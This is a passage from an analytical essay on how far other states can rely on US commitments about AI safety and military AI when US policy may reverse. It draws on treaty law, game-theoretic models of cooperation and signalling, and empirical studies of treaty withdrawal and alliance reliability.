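# How far other states can rely on American AI commitments when US policy may reverse

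## What an American promise consists of, and who can undo it

In 2020 the Trump administration gave one year's notice that the United States would leave the World Health Organization. Joe Biden rescinded the notice on January 20, 2021, the day he took office.

*International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan 2023), a survey of how the United States enters and leaves its agreements, mentions the episode in a footnote. Other governments had to plan for an American exit and then, some months later, for the United States to stay. They face the same difficulty with artificial intelligence. American companies build the most capable AI systems, so the safety of people elsewhere depends partly on what the US government promises about how those companies, and its own armed forces, will develop, test, share and use them. That government can change hands every four years, and it sometimes reverses its own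 policy sooner.

A commitment is a state's public promise about its future conduct, whether or not the promise has legal force. A reversal occurs when a government abandons a commitment that it or its predecessor made. A commitment's credibility is how likely other states think it is to be kept. If a partner has doubts, the discount is the difference between what the promise would be worth to it if certain and what it is worth given those doubts. Suppose an ally would give up 90 units of something it values for guaranteed access to American safety tests, but thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the access will end before it is of any use. The promise is then worth about 60 units to that ally, a discount of about 30, and even less if the ally would have to close its own testing program in the meantime.

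### The legal forms

International lawyers call any binding agreement between states a treaty. In American law, the word covers only agreements that two thirds of the Senate approve and the president then ratifies. Every other binding agreement is an executive agreement, and Mulligan cites estimates that these make up more than 90 percent of the total. A foreign government may therefore believe it has a treaty when, under American law, it has something weaker. Many promises create no duty in international law at all. The table lists the forms of promise roughly from hardest to easiest to undo.

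| Form | Who makes it | Who can end it | How fast | Example outside AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | President, with two thirds of the Senate | In practice the president, though Congress disputes this for NATO | After the notice period in the text, one year for NATO | North Atlantic Treaty, 1949 |
| Agreement approved by Congress | President, with a majority in both houses | President, unless the statute restricts it; Congress, by a new law | After the notice period in the statute or the text | North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), in force from 1994 |
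| Agreement by the president alone | President | The same president or any later one | After the notice period in the text; 12 months is a common default | Vietnam Peace Agreement, 1973 |
| Political declaration | President or senior officials | The same president or any later one | At once | Helsinki Accords, 1975 |
| Executive order | President | The same president or any later one | At once | Order to close the Guantánamo Bay prison, 2009 |
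| Agency arrangement | Head of an agency, within its existing powers | The agency, or a president who directs it | As soon as the agency stops, unless its terms require notice | Exchange of mail with foreign post offices, from 1792 |

Treaties are less secure than their place in the table suggests. The Constitution sets out how to make a treaty but not how to end one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026), presidents and Congress usually ended treaties together in the 19th century, but during the 20th it became normal for presidents to act alone. Jimmy Carter ended the defense treaty with Taiwan that way, and George W. Bush did the same with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with Russia. Members of Congress sued both times, but the courts dismissed the cases without deciding who has the power to end a treaty.

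In 2020 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions the executive branch treats as binding, argued that only the president has the power to withdraw from a treaty. The opinion concerned the Treaty on Open Skies, which lets its members make observation flights over one another's territory. Congress had required 120 days' warning before any exit, but the administration gave notice to the other parties without meeting that requirement.

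Congress responded in 2023 with the first statute that forbids a president to quit a treaty unilaterally. Under the U.S. Code's *Limitation on withdrawal from the North Atlantic Treaty Organization*, the president needs either the consent of two thirds of the senators present or an act of Congress. Marco Rubio, one of the two senators who introduced the measure, is now secretary of state. Nobody has tested the law. The Congressional Research Service thinks judges are now less likely to dismiss such a case as a political matter, but sees a greater hurdle in finding a plaintiff, who must show an injury of their own. In *The potential US withdrawal from NATO under American law*, the Polish Institute of International Affairs judges the protection incomplete because Congress removed a provision from the bill before passing it. So even the treaty that Congress has done most to protect depends on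 a statute that the president's lawyers already have an argument for ignoring. A treaty is more reliable at giving other states warning of a withdrawal than at preventing one, and NATO's gives them a year.

Approval by Congress can give a similar delay. The law under which the United States joined the World Health Organization required one year's notice, so Biden was able to cancel the withdrawal before it took effect. Where the statute places no limit on withdrawal, presidents claim the right to leave on their own. The Office of Legal Counsel took that position on NAFTA in 2018, against scholars who hold that Congress has authority over foreign commerce. The dispute never reached a court because Donald Trump negotiated a replacement that Congress approved. Some scholars argue that the president may be able to leave an agreement but cannot repeal the domestic law that carries it out, which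 matters to a trading partner. *Withdrawal from International Agreements* (Mulligan, 2018) gives a small example, a provision of American trade law that generally keeps the agreed duties in place for a year after a trade agreement ends.

An agreement that rests on the president's own powers still binds the United States under international law. If it has no exit clause but implies a right to withdraw, the default notice period is 12 months. Under US law, the president can give that notice without anyone's permission.

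A state can drop a political declaration at any time, without notice and without breaking international law, and the consequences depend on how its partners respond. Under State Department rules, an agreement governed by no other law is presumed binding unless its text provides otherwise, so when a declaration lacks legal force, its drafters usually intended that. Declarations can still carry weight, and 35 states thought it worth signing the Helsinki Accords on borders, human rights and cooperation in Europe. But Congress has little control over them. The executive branch has had to report significant declarations to Congress only since September 2023, and it does not have to report those that rest on defense or intelligence powers, an exemption of some importance for military AI.

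Executive orders are weaker still as promises to foreigners, because no foreign government is a party to them. In January 2009 Barack Obama ordered the Guantánamo prison closed within a year, to wide approval abroad. It stayed open, and in January 2018 Trump revoked the instruction to close it. Agency arrangements vary more in strength. An act of Congress authorized the postal exchanges of 1792, but an arrangement without such an act lasts only as long as the agency has the money, staff and permission to continue it.

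### Where American promises on AI sit

Nearly all American promises about AI safety fall in the last three rows of the table. Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, listed the main ones shortly before Trump returned to office in January 2025. Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump revoked soon after his return, called on the United States to lead other nations toward common safety principles. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which American officials drafted and more than 50 countries endorsed, is not legally binding. Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to maintain human control of AI in the nuclear domain and reaffirmed this in November 2024, but neither country's legislature voted on their statements. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes links government testing bodies, and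 Biden's executive order created the American one.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI comes closest to an exception. It binds states that ratify it, but the Biden administration signed it in September 2024 and left office without ratifying it.

A promise that is easy to revoke may still survive. Just Security expected change under Trump to be more gradual than his campaign suggested, partly because agencies had routines that would be slow to dismantle, and partly because his own orders of 2019 and 2020 had also called for safe and trustworthy AI. Joint testing gives that forecast some support. In July 2026 the British AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American institute under its new name, published the UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities (2026), a joint study of a Chinese model. The support is limited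 because testing a rival's model suits an administration that wants to stay ahead of China, and the study does not show what would happen if the two governments disagreed about an American model.

### Three sources of reversal

A new president is the most visible cause of a reversal and the easiest to prepare for, because election dates are known in advance and candidates announce what they plan to undo. Trump promised during the 2024 campaign to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, so allies had no reason to be surprised by the repeal.

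An administration can also change its own position without warning. The first Trump administration was reluctant to join the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body that began work in June 2020, but joined after deciding that membership would help reduce China's influence. A motive of that kind can lapse, and where a promise has no notice period and no statute behind it, the same officials can withdraw as quickly as they joined.

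Congress and the courts can also defeat a promise that the president wants to keep. In 1986 Congress overrode Ronald Reagan's veto and ordered his administration to end an air services agreement with South Africa, which it did. More often, Congress fails to act. The United States did not ratify the Genocide Convention until 1988, 40 years after the United Nations adopted it. Even ratification may not be enough, because many treaty provisions have no force in American courts until Congress passes a law to carry them out. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a president's order for a state court to give effect to such a provision could not override the state's rules of procedure.

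That ruling stopped a president from carrying out a promise, but in the lawsuits over treaty exits, courts declined to stop presidents from abandoning one. The problem may be worse for AI than for arms control because private companies build the systems. A president can order the armed forces to keep a promise about weapons, but will often need a statute to make an unwilling company keep one about its models.

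### Why the leading state's word matters most

Any limit on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, has to hold in the country that builds them first. If that country breaks the limit, it produces systems that no other government has had a chance to study and that nobody else can match for a while. A breach by the country in second place would only close some of the distance to the leader. Cooperation short of a limit also depends on the leading country, because foreign officials can examine a new frontier model before its release only if the state or company that has it lets them.

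The United States has so far been that leader, by a margin of months. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, on which every frontier model since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, carried out in April 2026, found a similar gap using CAISI's own tests, with the Chinese model about eight months behind the frontier.

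Other measures show almost no gap. Caixin Global (2026), citing Stanford University's AI Index, reported that the best American and Chinese models were 2.7 percent apart in performance. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put the difference in October at around 3 percent. A few points on a test can represent several months of work, especially when the leading models all score near the top, so these figures contradict Epoch's less than they seem to.

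How Moonshot's Chinese model Kimi K3 compares with American models depends heavily on the test. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that, on its release in July 2026, Kimi K3 beat the leading American models at front-end coding, the building of what users see on a website. A week later, a British and American study tested its hacking ability. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that it scored 32.2 percent, against an average of 76.2 percent for top American models.

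The trend is also in dispute. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed closed ones by only four months. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, which suggests the gap between American and Chinese models may be narrower, though Epoch AI compares open models with closed ones, not Chinese with American ones. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) projected in late November that chip controls and other American restrictions could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. Seven months is a reasonable working estimate, though anything from four to nine is defensible.

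How quick an exit is depends on how it compares with the American lead, which Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, also takes to be about seven months. Finke imagines an agreement between China and the NATO members to cap the computing power used to train a model. The great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations, because they would have no technical means of halting one another's work. Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, shorter than in most of the 86 agreements in an earlier study, because the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about that long and the members would need time to respond to a newcomer. A president can drop a political declaration in an afternoon, whereas NATO's one-year notice period is longer than the whole American lead.

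## What game theory says about promises from a government that may be replaced

The chance that the United States will reverse a promise and the warning it gives beforehand affect a partner's decision differently. A simple model can separate the two effects. It starts from the prisoner's dilemma, the game political scientists most often use to study cooperation between states. Each year, the United States and a partner each choose whether to cooperate, for instance by holding back from a dangerous kind of AI training, or to defect. The table shows the partner's payoffs in arbitrary units. These payoffs and the results calculated from them below are illustrative and do not measure anything about AI.

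| | United States cooperates | United States defects |
|---|---|---|
| Partner cooperates | R = 3 (reward) | S = −5 (sucker's payoff) |
| Partner defects | T = 9 (temptation) | P = 1 (punishment) |

The order T > R > P > S makes this a prisoner's dilemma. In any single year, both the partner and the United States do better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and each gets 1 instead of the 3 each would get if both cooperated.

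### A repeated game with a chance of reversal

States that meet every year can do better. Under a strategy called the grim trigger, each state cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever. Whether the threat works depends on the discount factor d, the weight a state gives to a payoff next year relative to the same payoff today. With d = 0.9, ten units next year are worth nine now. A partner that cheats gets T once and P in every later year, while one that cooperates gets R every year. McGillivray and Smith (2000), in *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments*, restate the standard result that cooperating is at least as good as cheating if d is at least (T − R)/(T − P), which here is 6/8, or 0.75.

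Now suppose that each year there is a chance p that the United States reverses its policy for good, whatever the partner has done. Suppose also that the partner sees the reversal before it makes its own choice for the year, so that it defects too and gets P, not S. Each year of cooperation is worth R − P = 2 more to the partner than a year of mutual defection. Next year's margin counts for only d of its present value, and there is only a 1 − p chance that it will still exist, so the whole stream is worth (R − P)/[1 − d(1 − p)]. Cheating now is worth T − P = 8 more than mutual defection, once. The partner therefore cooperates only if

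d(1 − p) ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

At a yearly risk of 10 percent, the left side is 0.81, above the threshold of 0.75. At 20 percent it is 0.72 and the partner defects, even though the United States has so far kept its word. Patience and political risk enter the condition only as a product. A partner with d = 0.9 that sees a 10 percent risk behaves like a partner with d = 0.81 that sees none, so American officials cannot tell from its conduct whether it is short-sighted or doubts them. The condition also applies to the sitting American government. If it expects a successor to end the arrangement anyway, it has less future cooperation to lose by cheating now.

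A partner that has already acted when it learns of the reversal is worse off, because it gets S for that year. Its condition becomes

[(R − P) − dp(P − S)] / [1 − d(1 − p)] ≥ T − P.

With S = −5 and a yearly risk of 10 percent, the left side is 7.7 and the right side is 8, so cooperation fails, even though a partner with warning would accept that risk.

| Yearly risk of reversal | Chance of reversal within four years | Value of cooperating, with warning | Value of cooperating, without warning |
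|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 20 | 20 |
| 5% | 19% | 13.8 | 11.9 |
| 10% | 34% | 10.5 | 7.7 |
| 15% | 48% | 8.5 | 5.1 |
| 20% | 59% | 7.1 | 3.3 |

*The partner cooperates if the value is at least 8.*

The partner can accept a yearly risk of reversal of almost 17 percent if it gets warning, but only 9.5 percent if it doesn't. Over a presidential term, these amount to slightly more than an even chance of reversal and about one chance in three. In this example, a notice period long enough for the partner to stop in time cuts its loss from doubt by nearly a quarter, though it doesn't make the United States more likely to keep its word. Most American promises on AI have no notice period.

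The same arithmetic shows how far to discount a promise. Suppose the United States promises a benefit worth b every year, starting now, such as access to the results of its safety tests. If the promise is certain to last, it is worth 10b. If there is an even chance of permanent reversal over every four years, spread evenly at about 16 percent a year, it is worth about 4.1b, a discount of nearly 60 percent. But reversals tend to follow elections. If they can occur only at the start of a new term, the promise is worth 5.1b when made at the start of a term and 3.3b when made in the last year. If a later president may also restore what an earlier one withdrew, so that every new term brings an even chance that the promise is in force, the value at the start of the first term rises to 6.7b. To work out the discount, a partner therefore needs to know when in the term the promise was made and whether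 a withdrawn promise may be restored, as well as the odds at each election.

Some AI problems are not prisoner's dilemmas. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI models, treats limits on autonomous weapons as one, because each side's greatest fear is being bound while the other secretly speeds ahead. But it treats the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, a game in which each player prefers to cooperate as long as the other does. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) similarly calls a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, a trust dilemma, because the conditions that would make winning attractive are also those in which war and loss of control are most likely.

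Doubts about Washington can prevent cooperation even when the partner has no wish to cheat. If the temptation in the example falls from 9 to 2, the game becomes a stag hunt, in which the partner gains nothing by cheating a faithful United States. In a single year's play, it still cooperates only if it is at least 86 percent sure that the United States will too, because it loses so much if it cooperates and the United States defects. A one-in-five risk of reversal would therefore lead it to defect.

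### Making a promise costly to break

A government can try to lower p by making its promise hard to reverse. The economist Thomas Schelling developed this idea for nuclear deterrence in the 1950s. He argued that a state gains credibility by limiting its own options, so that it cannot break its word or would lose too much by doing so.

The political scientist James Fearon gave the idea its standard form. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon 1994) models a crisis in which two leaders choose at each moment whether to attack, escalate or back down. A leader who backs down incurs an audience cost, which grows as the public confrontation goes on. Leaders who do not mean to fight therefore have a reason to give way early, so each side can learn about the other's willingness to fight from its persistence in a way it could not from words. *Signaling Foreign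 Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make their signals credible. Tying hands creates a cost that a leader bears later, and only if they fail to follow through. Sinking costs means bearing a cost in advance whatever happens, for example by mobilizing troops. In both versions of the model, leaders never bluff by sending a costly signal and then backing down.

That result depends on treating the two mechanisms separately. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, pointed out that mobilization combines them, because troops cost money and also make fighting more attractive once deployed. In a model with both effects, bluffing becomes possible. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, sorted signals by when the sender pays and whether the cost depends on the sender's later actions, which gives two further types. The AI examples in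 the table are hypothetical.

| | Cost is fixed | Cost depends on later conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Sender pays now | Sunk cost: building a joint testing laboratory | Reducible cost: a deposit that the state recovers if it complies |
| Sender pays later | Installment cost: the laboratory's yearly budget | Tied hands: a pledge that voters would punish the president for breaking |

In Quek's experiments, sunk costs, installment costs and tied hands made a signal more credible only when the costs were high. Reducible costs increased credibility even when they were low.

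In all these models, the government that makes a promise also decides whether to keep it, which limits the models' use for promises that must survive an election. An audience cost falls on a leader who breaks their own promise. A successor who campaigned against the promise, as Trump did against Biden's executive order on AI, may instead face an audience cost for keeping it. Sunk costs are evidence that the government paying them is sincere, but its partners may not doubt that, and the money is already spent when a successor takes office, so it cannot affect the successor's decision. A successor can also stop paying installments, and Quek concedes that where this is possible, installment costs may need tied hands to support them.

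To bind a successor, a promise must carry a penalty for breaking it that falls on the state rather than on the person who made the promise. A statute does this to some extent, as does a foreign government that would retaliate no matter who was president. *The Manhattan Trap* sets a very high standard, under which a commitment device works if it makes cooperation the best choice even when the other side defects. A public statement is relatively weak by that standard.

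Governments may not want to make promises that are harder to revoke. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025), which concentrates on the Cold War, argues that states do not tie their hands. They prefer flexible commitments because they fear being dragged into the wrong war. In AI, the corresponding fear is having to honor a limit while a rival breaks it. If Reiter is right, the revocable form of most American promises on AI is normal behavior for a state and not in itself a sign of bad faith, though other states have just as much reason to discount those promises. Other states also have reason to be wary of stronger commitment devices, because a state that can bind itself to a promise can also bind itself to a threat. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes the ability to make credible commitments as dual-use.

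Another reason audience costs fit AI poorly is that they arise only if somebody notices the breach. Troop movements are hard to hide and treaty withdrawals are public, but a government could stop enforcing a promise about what happens inside a private company without announcing it. The credibility of such a promise therefore depends partly on whether others can verify compliance.

### Punishing the leader and not the country

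Fearon assumes in his models that voters punish a leader who breaks a promise, although the voters may have wanted it broken. McGillivray and Smith offer a reason for voters to punish the leader anyway. In their model, other states punish a leader who cheats by refusing to cooperate until that leader leaves office, and then start afresh with the next one. Voters can therefore restore cooperation by replacing the leader.

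Two conditions have to hold. First, citizens must be willing to remove a leader who cheats. Removal burdens them with effort or disorder, valued at K, and they will accept it only if K is at most (R − P)d/(1 − d), the value of all the future cooperation they would regain. With the payoffs used above, that limit is 18. Citizens may remove the leader even if they gained from the cheating. Second, the leader must value office. If holding office is worth V a year, an accountable leader cooperates when d is at least (T − R)/(T − R + V). McGillivray and Smith use T = 4, R = 3 and P = 2, for which the ordinary grim trigger requires a discount factor of 0.5. If office is worth 10, the requirement drops to about 0.09, so even very impatient governments would cooperate.

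This is fairly encouraging for a country whose policy changes with its presidents. Its partners would not hold one administration's reversal against the next, and a lapse would last only a term or two. In the earlier example, the possibility of restoration raised the value of a promise from 5.1b to 6.7b.

But the theory helps only where both leaders are accountable to their citizens. If either is not, the conditions for cooperation are the same as under the ordinary grim trigger. The theory may therefore apply to American promises to Britain or Japan, but it gives no additional reason to expect an agreement with China to hold.

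Cooperation also depends on the leader's wish to stay in office. In *Reelection Incentives and the Sustainability of International Cooperation*, Conconi and Sahuguet studied a prisoner's dilemma between countries whose leaders serve limited but renewable terms, and found that the best cooperative outcome can last only if the leaders can be re-elected. A second-term American president cannot be re-elected. In McGillivray and Smith's model, such a president would take the gain from cheating and leave on schedule, and partners would at once resume cooperation with the successor. A party that expected to suffer at the next election might restrain the president, but McGillivray and Smith leave open whether partners should hold a leader, a party or a whole bureaucracy responsible. They also assume, for technical convenience, that a leader who has lost office never returns. Trump returned after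 four years, so partners who had started afresh with Biden had to deal with Trump again.

Leader-specific punishment is also weakened by the small number of leading AI states. It works through R − P, the yearly loss that Americans suffer when a partner stops cooperating, and this loss is small if the partner has little that the United States needs. If the loss in the example fell from 2 to 0.1, the highest cost American voters would accept to remove the president responsible would fall from 18 to 0.9. Few governments can withhold anything that American voters would miss, and those most worried about American conduct are often also the most dependent on the United States.

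### Why incumbents sign treaties that may not last

Incumbents consider the next election when they choose how strong to make a promise. *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties* (Battaglini and Harstad, 2016) models that choice for environmental agreements. A home country can reduce the pollution it sends abroad, at a cost. Its government negotiates a treaty with a foreign country, and the treaty sets a sanction for failing to make the reduction. An election follows, and the winner decides whether to comply or accept the sanction. The "green" party minds the cost of compliance less than the median voter does, and the "brown" party minds it more.

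Suppose, for illustration, that the green party loses 2 by complying with a treaty, the median voter loses 3 and the brown party loses 4. A treaty with a sanction above 4 makes both parties comply, and Battaglini and Harstad call it strong. With a sanction below 2, neither party complies and the treaty is ineffective. In between, only the green party complies and the treaty is weak. Only a weak treaty is useful in a campaign, because the parties would behave differently under it, which gives voters a reason to choose between them. A green incumbent sets the sanction at 4, the highest level at which the brown party would still break the treaty. The median voter would rather lose 3 by complying than suffer a sanction of 4, and so gains by keeping the green party in office. A brown incumbent sets the sanction at 2, where the median voter would rather suffer it than comply, and so gains by keeping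 the brown party in office.

Other issues also affect the election, so a weak treaty improves the incumbent's odds without deciding the result. When holding office is valuable enough, incumbents of either party always sign a weak treaty, even if both countries would be better off with a strong treaty or with none. On this account, the agreement appeals to the government that signs it partly because it could be reversed.

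The model also predicts treaties with overly ambitious targets. An incumbent who knows that the rival party may not comply in full raises the target to keep the expected reduction at the right level. Battaglini and Harstad see this pattern in the Kyoto climate talks of 1997, where Vice President Al Gore, who planned to run for president, pushed American negotiators from a modest target to a cut of 7 percent. The government dropped plans to ratify after George W. Bush won in 2000, though unanimous opposition in the Senate could explain that just as well.

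Battaglini and Harstad (2020) later presented their result as applying to international treaties in general, but theorists disagree on its prediction that treaties will be too ambitious. Spycher (2024), in *Elections and Political Polarisation*, models an environmental agreement between two countries and finds that electoral pressure often forces a green incumbent to lower their ambitions. A partner therefore cannot tell from the size of an American promise alone whether the government making it expects it to last.

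The model's assumption about sanctions is the one least likely to hold for AI. In the basic model, the foreign country is certain to impose the sanction, and the two governments can set it as high as they like. No country can threaten the leading AI power so freely. If the strongest available sanction would hurt the United States less than compliance would hurt even the more willing political party, neither party would comply. The treaty would then be ineffective in Battaglini and Harstad's sense, and a change of government would make no difference.

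In the model, investment in clean technology lowers the cost of compliance for both parties, and enough of it makes both comply without a sanction. Better and cheaper safety testing might do the same for an AI agreement. But in the model, an incumbent under electoral pressure invests less than that, because a treaty that the opposition would also honor wins no votes. The mechanism also works only if voters care about the agreement, and many AI arrangements, such as those between testing agencies, are too technical to affect an election.

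### Bargaining before an election

Battaglini and Harstad leave out renegotiation, though new governments would often rather reopen an agreement than abandon it. Trump announced in April 2017 that he would renegotiate NAFTA, and terminate it only if he could not get a fair deal. Buisseret and Bernhardt model this kind of bargaining in *Reelection and Renegotiation* (2018). A foreign government offers the home government a payment or concession for taking part in a joint project. An election follows between a party relatively friendly to the project and one relatively hostile to it. The winner can continue on the existing terms, ask for better ones or walk away.

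In Buisseret and Bernhardt's model, if the deal has no influence on the election, the two governments sign whenever the project benefits them jointly today, whatever the risk of a hostile successor. A 20 percent risk was enough to prevent cooperation in the repeated game, but here the foreign government pays for each period only if the home government carries out the project in that period, so a reversal never leaves it having paid for work that was not done. A partner of the United States can protect itself in the same way by giving only as much as it gets. It cannot do so if, in return for the American promise, it must first give up something it could not easily rebuild, such as its own testing institute or chip industry.

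The results change once voters respond to the deal. A hostile government can threaten more credibly to walk away, so it gets better terms in a renegotiation, but it may also end a project that voters want to keep. Voters therefore lean toward the hostile party when the existing terms are poor, and prefer a friendly party that will preserve the terms when they are already generous. For example, a project might be worth 5 to the foreign government, −1 to the friendly party, −3 to the hostile party and 0 to a voter. This voter supports the hostile party at a payment of 2, although the friendly party's views are closer to their own, but supports the friendly party at a payment of 4.

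A foreign government that wants the friendly incumbent to win therefore has a reason to be generous just before the vote. If the election is close enough, the two governments may even sign a deal that leaves them jointly worse off in the short run. A hostile incumbent has the opposite incentive, because a good deal would persuade voters that they no longer need a hard bargainer. It signs only if the project is jointly worthwhile and the election is not too close. When it does sign, it gets a higher payment than a friendly government would.

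If this is right, some of the promises easiest to get from Washington are also among the most exposed to reversal. A friendly administration is most willing to sign late in its term, when the promise is worth least to a partner worried about reversal (3.3b against 5.1b in the earlier example). The Biden administration signed the Council of Europe's AI convention two months before the 2024 election, which fits the pattern, although negotiators finish treaties late in a term for many other reasons. Under the model, a partner does better to approach a hostile administration early in its term. Both conclusions assume that American voters notice what foreigners offer on AI and vote accordingly, and little in AI diplomacy so far resembles the loans and budget rebates that Buisseret and Bernhardt have in mind.

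### Fast change and gains that nobody can reverse

AI may violate two assumptions shared by all the models with repeated play. The first is that a state survives the other side's breach and can respond to it. The second is that the game stays the same from one round to the next, and a state that cheats collects the temptation payoff, T, only once.

Rapid change can suddenly raise the temptation to break an agreement. McGillivray and Smith note that if T, the payoff from defecting while the other side cooperates, jumps from 4 to 10 for a single period in their example, the discount factor needed for cooperation rises from 0.5 to 0.875. A research breakthrough could have that effect in AI, so an agreement that was safe when two governments signed it might fail a year later, even with the same leaders in office.

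The length of a round also matters. A round lasts as long as a breach can go unnoticed or unanswered, which need not be a year. If the partner could detect and answer a reversal within three months, it would cooperate even at a 20 percent yearly risk of reversal without warning, although cooperation failed badly at that risk in the table. The benefit disappears if progress is so rapid that three months of cheating does as much damage as a year used to do. With an American lead of about seven months, both possibilities are plausible.

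Irreversible gains are a more serious difficulty, and doubts about American policy make a partner much easier to tempt with them. In the example, at a 10 percent yearly risk of American reversal, with warning, cooperation is worth 20.5 in total to the partner and ordinary cheating is worth 18. If one year of cheating also brings a 4 percent chance of a permanent lead, worth 9 in every later year, the value of cheating rises to 20.9 and cooperation ends. If the partner trusted the United States completely, cooperation would be worth 30, and the chance of a permanent lead would have to reach about 17 percent before cooperation ended.

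Models of AI races include a decisive victory but tend to omit elections. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two players whose race ends when one of them builds superintelligence, and concludes that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. The paper notes that its model omits the four-year American election cycle. It also says that a moratorium would probably be rational in fewer cases with more than two players, and that in a version with successive moves, a pause would probably make sense only until the gain from further safety work fell below the gain from getting ahead of the opponent. A new administration might disagree with its predecessor about when that point comes, even if the technology had not changed.

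The danger of the technology, however, gives even a leading state a reason to join a treaty. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of agreements that devices in AI chips would help to enforce, a state with an 80 percent chance of winning the AI race might still join, on plausible assumptions about the value of winning and the probability of catastrophe. If the leader were still unwilling, the state behind could offer concessions.

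How dangerous a race must be before mutual restraint is worthwhile depends on the payoffs. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two players choose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A single round is not a prisoner's dilemma, because two unsafe players do better than two safe ones. Over the whole race, two safe players can expect 59 points each, while two unsafe players can each expect 68 points multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Mutual safety is therefore better for both players when the risk of disaster exceeds about 13 percent. Below that level, both do better by racing, so the credibility of a promise to hold back does not matter.

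## What past treaties, alliances and the Iran deal show

The models don't establish how often a change of government breaks a commitment, or whether other states trust a country less after it has broken one. These are empirical questions, and most studies of them concern treaties and military alliances, which are firmer promises than nearly anything the United States has offered on AI.

### How often states leave treaties

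Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, made the first systematic count of withdrawals from multilateral treaties, which can continue after one member leaves. Between 1945 and 2004, states ratified such treaties 32,021 times and withdrew 1,547 times, or about once for every 21 ratifications. Of the 5,416 treaties concluded after 1945, only 191, or 3.5 percent, had lost a member through withdrawal. Withdrawals were still more common than lawyers had thought, and Helfer notes that one has occurred every ten days on average since 1975. Older treaties were more likely to have lost members. Of those concluded between 1945 and 1949, 14 percent had lost at least one, perhaps because states tend to leave agreements that no longer serve their purpose.

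A low overall rate of exit from treaties is weak evidence that the United States will keep its promises on AI. Helfer's data cover treaties but not political declarations, and they don't show which countries leave most often. They also exclude withdrawal notices that a state took back before they took effect, so they would omit a case like the American notice to the World Health Organization in 2020. Nor do they include breaches, which a state may hide. Helfer sees advantages in easy exit, since more governments will join a treaty, and promise more in it, if they know they can leave. But partners who expect one another to leave invest less in complying.

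In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, Nyarko followed 7,966 American agreements from 1982 to 2012 using survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use to estimate how long patients live. Treaties approved by the Senate lasted significantly longer than executive agreements, even after Nyarko controlled for other factors. Nyarko attributes the difference to the political effort of winning two thirds of the Senate, because a president who makes that effort shows that the promise is serious.

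That is plausible, but presidents may also choose the treaty form for promises that would have lasted anyway. In a reply, Koremenos (2019) draws attention to how durability is measured. An agreement counts as alive while it stays in *Treaties in Force*, the government's official list. It can drop off that list because it expired or because a better agreement replaced it, so a short life doesn't prove that a promise was broken. Treaties, the more durable form, are also falling out of use. The Senate approved only 19 treaties under Barack Obama, the lowest number since Gerald Ford's presidency, according to Nyarko.

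### New governments and old alliances

Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, tested whether domestic change leads states to break commitments. They examined bilateral alliances from 1919 to 2001 and recorded when a leader came to power with support from different groups in society than the predecessor had. Such a change was associated with decisions to abandon alliances before their scheduled end in nondemocracies, but had no effect in democracies.

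Leeds and Mattes (2022), in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, extended the work to votes in the UN General Assembly, economic sanctions and trade, using data from 1918 to 2018. Democracies again had steadier policies than nondemocracies on alliances, UN votes and sanctions. But on trade, a new supporting coalition made policy change more likely in both. Leeds and Mattes attribute the steadiness to the way democracies select leaders and make policy, which limits both the incentive and the opportunity to change policy.

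This is the best evidence that partners should not discount American promises heavily, and it covers a century. But if democracies keep their alliances because their rules make change difficult, the finding should not extend to promises that a president can drop alone. Access to American chips and models may also be more like trade than an alliance. And an average across many democracies can hide one that behaves differently. In *New Rice book*, Rice University's announcement of the 2022 study, Leeds suggested that Brexit and Donald Trump's foreign policy changes might be exceptions, and said the book considers whether political polarization could alter the pattern.

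In *Polarization and International Politics* (2025), Rachel Myrick argues that democracies have been steadier, more believable and more reliable than other states because their leaders answer to voters, legislatures and courts, and that this accountability weakens as political parties move apart. *Five Questions on Polarization and International Politics* (Myrick 2026) describes an experiment run before the 2024 election in which 4,000 Americans read about a president's response to an international crisis. Half read that the president was Kamala Harris and half that it was Donald Trump. Respondents tended to approve of a response from their own party's president and disapprove of the same response from the other party's president.

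If voters treat broken promises the same way, audience costs at home will do little to restrain a president, because supporters will forgive the breach and opponents would have disapproved anyway. The experiment was about crises, though, not agreements. Myrick also finds that foreign policy is less polarized in the United States than in South Korea, Taiwan or Israel, and lists investment in technological competitiveness among the issues where the two parties still largely agree. Other states may therefore be able to rely more on American promises that help the United States compete than on those that hold it back.

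### How American polarization looks from abroad

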